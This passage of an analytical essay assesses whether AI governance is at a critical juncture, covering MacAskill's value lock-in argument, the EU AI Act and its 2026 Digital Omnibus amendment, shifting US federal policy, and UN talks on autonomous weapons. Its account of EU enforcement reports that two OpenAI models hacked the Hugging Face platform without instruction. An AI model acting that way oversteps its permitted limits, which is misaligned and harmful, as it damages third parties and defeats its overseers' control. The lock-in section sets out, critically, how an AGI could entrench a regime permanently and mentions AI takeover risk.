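| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries, G20 | A new British cyber agency; no international body with jurisdiction | A weakened World Health Organization without enforcement powers |
| Agreement on the cause | Strong | Fairly strong among technical experts | Weak, with disputes over origins and expertise |
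| Accepted authority | Emergency powers for financial officials | Technical experts | Divided among national governments |
| Lasting international result | Substantial | Small | Little |

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter most, especially as only one produced substantial international rules. Chatham House chose them for variety, and because all three are crises, they cannot show how often states reach agreement without a crisis. The comparison is still a useful warning, because AI currently looks more like COVID-19 than like banking. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the leading powers have conflicting interests, that international institutions are weak and that governments disagree about basic facts. After a serious accident at an American AI company, China might well blame the United States instead of seeing a shared danger.

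They propose preparing now, with off-the-shelf treaties, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, stronger safety institutes and diplomatic back-channels. Some of this preparation needs the same cooperation that the deadlock is supposed to prevent. They allow that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, but if that coordination is enough to agree on risk limits in advance, the deadlock is less complete than their argument suggests.

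### AI that makes lock-in permanent

The fourth argument is about much longer periods. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make it in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what might happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. MacAskill develops it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The argument covers institutions ranging from a single country's government to a world government, and the values they enforce.

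MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which defines a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This is broader than being unable to leave a chosen path, because it also covers cases such as a ruling group that could change society but never wants to.

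The argument starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, may arrive within our lifetimes. A dominant power could then use it to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the government, or makes all military and police robots obey the constitution.
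3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted from their purpose.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can desert them. Automation would also remove this old limit on rulers, because machines built to be loyal would not desert.

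MacAskill argues that history could settle into a lasting state even though it has always been in flux, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. This is a reply to the objection that constant change will eventually erase the effects of any one decision. Death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions have upset every previous regime, and advanced technology might weaken all four threats. MacAskill estimates, from personal judgement rather than a data set, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century.

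The present is a critical juncture only if today's choices affect who controls AGI and under what rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving such problems to a future superintelligence, as some people would, because some opportunities will close before it can help. A group might seize power with less advanced AI and then control whatever came later. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate. Countries are already setting norms on autonomous weapons, and major agreements on outer space are likely by around 2027. The last significant space agreement survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, which shows that early rules can last in fairly stable conditions, but an intelligence explosion would be a much harder test.

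Critics had attacked an earlier version of the argument, which appeared in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objected that living forever guarantees neither stable values nor world domination. He argued that cities, firms and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change, and that old software degrades. He thought the argument depended on one AI getting far ahead of everyone else, which he considered unlikely. He also warned that a central power strong enough to prevent lock-in might cause it.

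The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objected that MacAskill offered no measure of how open the present is and paid too little attention to institutions. He also considered it utopian to expect most of the world's major powers to agree to set up a permanent institution, as they do in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scenario. MacAskill's later essay partly answers the second objection by describing how one dominant country, or even two rivals bound by a treaty, could achieve lock-in. It also offers a reply to Hanson's point about drifting values, since an unchanged copy could check its successors.

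That answer depends on building an AGI with exactly the intended goals, and on nobody being able to overpower it. These are the weakest premises. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat an AI takeover as a serious risk, so they can hardly assume that building such an AGI is easy. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century, listed lock-in among the series' weak points in *Weak point in "most important century"* and called the series' main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

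### Where the arguments conflict

Nagar and Eaves treat AI itself as the shock, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues think that governance will stay deadlocked until AI causes a disaster. Separating national from international governance resolves much of this conflict. A government can create a regulator on its own, but it needs other governments to make a treaty. National institutions may therefore be open to change while international rules are stuck.

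Even so, the first argument weakens the third. If rapid progress makes countries' institutions and beliefs diverge, they will have less in common when a crisis comes. Nagar and Eaves cite COVID-19 as a shock that governments understood in much the same way, while Chatham House cites it as a case of shared understanding collapsing. Both are partly right, because governments agreed that the disease was infectious but argued about where it came from and what to do. Governments do not even agree on what the main danger from AI is.

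Nagar and Eaves also expect poorer countries to develop different institutions, while Iluobe and Selvan fear that African countries will inherit the same rules as everyone else. Both could happen if governments adopt similar laws but differ in their capacity to enforce them.

Stix and Chatham House disagree less than they seem to. Chatham House's own cases suggest that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. If so, the decisive choices may come in the quiet years before a crisis, such as when officials draft a minor agency's mandate. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome was one such choice, and its importance went unnoticed for a long time.

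These writers disagree most sharply about when rival powers are most likely to reach an agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is before anyone knows who will lead in AI. They argue that the United States and China should both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, and that the eventual winner will have no reason to share. Wilkinson and colleagues think the race between the two countries makes agreement nearly impossible now. They better explain how the two governments have behaved, while MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how it would be rational for them to behave. A binding agreement between the two powers before any disaster would count heavily against Wilkinson and colleagues' view. If the two powers still cannot agree after a disaster, the case for waiting for a crisis will be much weaker.

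## Testing the claim on European, American and international rules

AI governance covers several institutions, so it needs more than one verdict. The obvious ones to test are the European Union's AI Act, US federal policy and international rules. The same questions apply to each. Have the constraints on choice loosened, and which options are feasible? Have any new rules gained supporters, staff or sunk costs (money already spent on complying) that would protect them? Does the record fit a critical juncture better than a near miss, gradual change or chronic instability?

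### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sought to regulate AI according to how it is used. It would have imposed strict duties on software for screening job applicants but not on spam filters. The plan did not deal well with general-purpose models, which can be used in thousands of applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, and critics of the EU often say this showed that the law was out of date before it passed.

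Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, replies that lawmakers had already seen the problem and adapted the law to it. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group where Uuk works, and others had warned about the gap in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, then chair of the Council (where member governments negotiate), suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took the idea further in 2022, and by the end of that year the governments had agreed on some duties for providers. Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023.

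Uuk helped shape these provisions and has reason to think well of them, but the dates are public record. The dates also count against treating ChatGPT's release as the start of a critical juncture. Governments were already moving towards rules for models and might well have adopted some without it, just as the European court might have announced its doctrines a few years after 1963.

The strictness of the rules was much less certain. In the autumn of 2023 several governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that general-purpose AI was among the most controversial subjects, and that negotiators compromised only on 8 December, after an unprecedented 36-hour session. This is the decision in the Act's history that could most plausibly have gone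 differently. If the opposing governments had held out, the duties on models might have been much weaker, or the dispute might have continued into the European elections of June 2024. Showing how close they came to holding out would probably require the negotiators' own papers.

Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model and explain it to companies that build on it, though open-source providers are usually exempt. Providers of the most capable models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

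The ideas behind the law changed much less than its text. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents on AI from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives in them stayed largely the same, even after ChatGPT's release. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the institute where Goldmann works, reports that Parliament believed throughout that AI could be governed effectively and kept calling for coordinated regulation. This is compatible with Uuk's account, since Parliament could extend an old belief in regulation to a new kind of product. But it suggests that lawmakers layered rules for AI models onto the original scheme without rethinking what the law was for. The study covers only Parliament, whereas the resistance in 2023 came from national governments, so it is of little help in judging how open the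 final negotiation was.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, the older part of the Act, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies had to comply. Negotiators failed to reach an expected deal in April 2026 because they disagreed about products that other safety laws already cover, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Without a deal by August, the original duties would have applied.

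Parliament passed the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council gave final approval on 29 June. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as the first substantive amendment to the Act and dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

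Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products on 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, also lists some tighter rules. From December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers get a grace period of three months instead of six for marking AI-generated content. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

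This is gradual change, because most of the Act survives, with some duties postponed and a few added. The delay may still do damage. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than necessary, which put them at a disadvantage to competitors that waited. If lawmakers postpone the duties again, companies will have good reason to wait, and few will have invested in complying with the high-risk rules.

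The model rules have more staff and company support. Uuk counts over 125 employees at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, and a panel of 60 independent experts. More than twenty companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a code of practice on how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the unit that evaluates models, which is the office's hardest task, had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities, which will handle most high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

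So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission wanted more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, and campaigners and two members of Parliament were urging it to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

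The negotiations of late 2023 were probably a critical juncture for the model rules, and it has closed. The best test will be the first time the Commission orders a large provider to change or withdraw a model. If the provider obeys and the member governments back the order, the 2023 compromise will have had the lasting effect that a juncture requires. If the governments respond by softening the law, the compromise will look more like one round in a continuing dispute.

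### Federal policy in the United States

American policy has changed direction several times since 2023:

| Date | Federal action | Force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on access to models before release | Voluntary for companies | Still in force |
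| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Compulsory | The models returned on 1 July |
| 29 September 2026 | Pledge by AI companies | "Morally binding" | Too recent to judge |

None of these was an act of Congress. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. An article on the legal site Mondaq calls the June 2026 order a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted anything it thought might slow AI down.

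The June order directs agencies to design a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Even so, the scheme needs permanent institutions. The National Security Agency will run classified tests of what models can do, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes these arrangements as "significant institutional architecture". An agency with its own tests and staff may defend the arrangements under the next president, which no one managed to do for Biden's order.

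Trump might easily not have signed the executive order. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. If he had dropped the idea, there would have been no such scheme, although the government would still have had other ways to stop a release.

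Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. Companies now have a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary scheme, but they cannot tell what the government will demand next. Levitsky and Murillo argue that people invest little in rules this unpredictable.

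The September pledge is weaker still. Its signatories included Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Some already did these things or had promised to. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments they had made earlier.

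The pledge allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which may turn out to matter. If companies hire auditors and set up committees, a later Congress could make these practices compulsory, and the auditors would have an interest in supporting that. For now, Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the pledge as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

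Some constraints on legislation have loosened, and industry opposition is less solid than it was. In July more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked for Washington's help in building a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026). In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. The law would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

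Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys reported in the *Financial Times* and cited in Uuk's November newsletter. They take control in January 2027, but a law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. On the day of the pledge, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

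American policy has shown some continuity despite the reversals. Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests, and Trump, after scrapping that order, came to want access to models before release. Though their views of regulation were very different, both administrations were probably reacting to the models' growing abilities. If so, some federal testing was likely whoever won the 2024 election. It is still unclear whether testing will be mandatory for companies and whether it will have a basis in law.

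So far, federal policy best fits chronic instability. It has few committed defenders, whereas state laws already have some. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws call recent incidents with AI agents a "warning shot". The new Congress may bring a real opening for change in 2027. If a federal law on the most powerful models survives the change of president in January 2029, that will be good evidence that the opening was a critical juncture. If federal policy is still made by executive order then, the midterms will have changed little.

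### International rules

For AI in general, the constraints on binding rules have hardly changed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention in May 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States opposes international regulation because it expects such rules to hold back innovation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland and Norway are leading an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports it. Such a body could be useful, but monitoring would not oblige anyone to change a model.

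The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, Trump explained why he had little interest in cooperating further: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" This is the deadlock that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, and they expect a crisis to break it. The Hugging Face hack was at most a small test of that prediction, since it did far less harm than a financial crash or a pandemic. EU officials now hope that the midterms have weakened Trump enough to make a global agreement more likely. That seems optimistic, because the president conducts treaty negotiations and treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

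Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, have got further. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible set of rules by 2028, but left open whether these would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed going straight to negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

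States probably did not come close to agreeing on a binding mandate, even though around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were all opposed. Under the consensus rule each of them would have had to give way, and nothing in the news reports suggests that they were close to doing so.

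The weaker mandate, however, could well have failed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced negotiators to cancel some formal meetings, and they spent hours overnight arguing about a few words. Russia could have blocked the agreement at the end but chose not to. A Russian veto might even have led to stronger rules, by driving their supporters to negotiate in another forum. Something similar happened with landmines. In 1996 the same convention produced only partial restrictions, so a group of governments negotiated a complete ban elsewhere and finished it the following year. The obvious drawback is that the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider the same route for autonomous weapons.

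The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons does not exist yet, so it has no staff or sunk costs, though the campaign for it has the support of the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. Once armies have bought such weapons and trained with them, they will have good reason to resist limits. Two more years of talks could therefore make a treaty harder to reach, even if the diplomats make progress.

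General AI rules have not had a critical juncture, and the weapons talks look like incremental change, with a few military powers still able to block everyone else. The end of the mandate in 2028 will be a fairly clear test. A binding text, whether agreed in this forum or by supporters who leave it, would suggest that the November 2026 decision began a real opening. If the members only agree to keep talking, those powers will still be able to block the rest.
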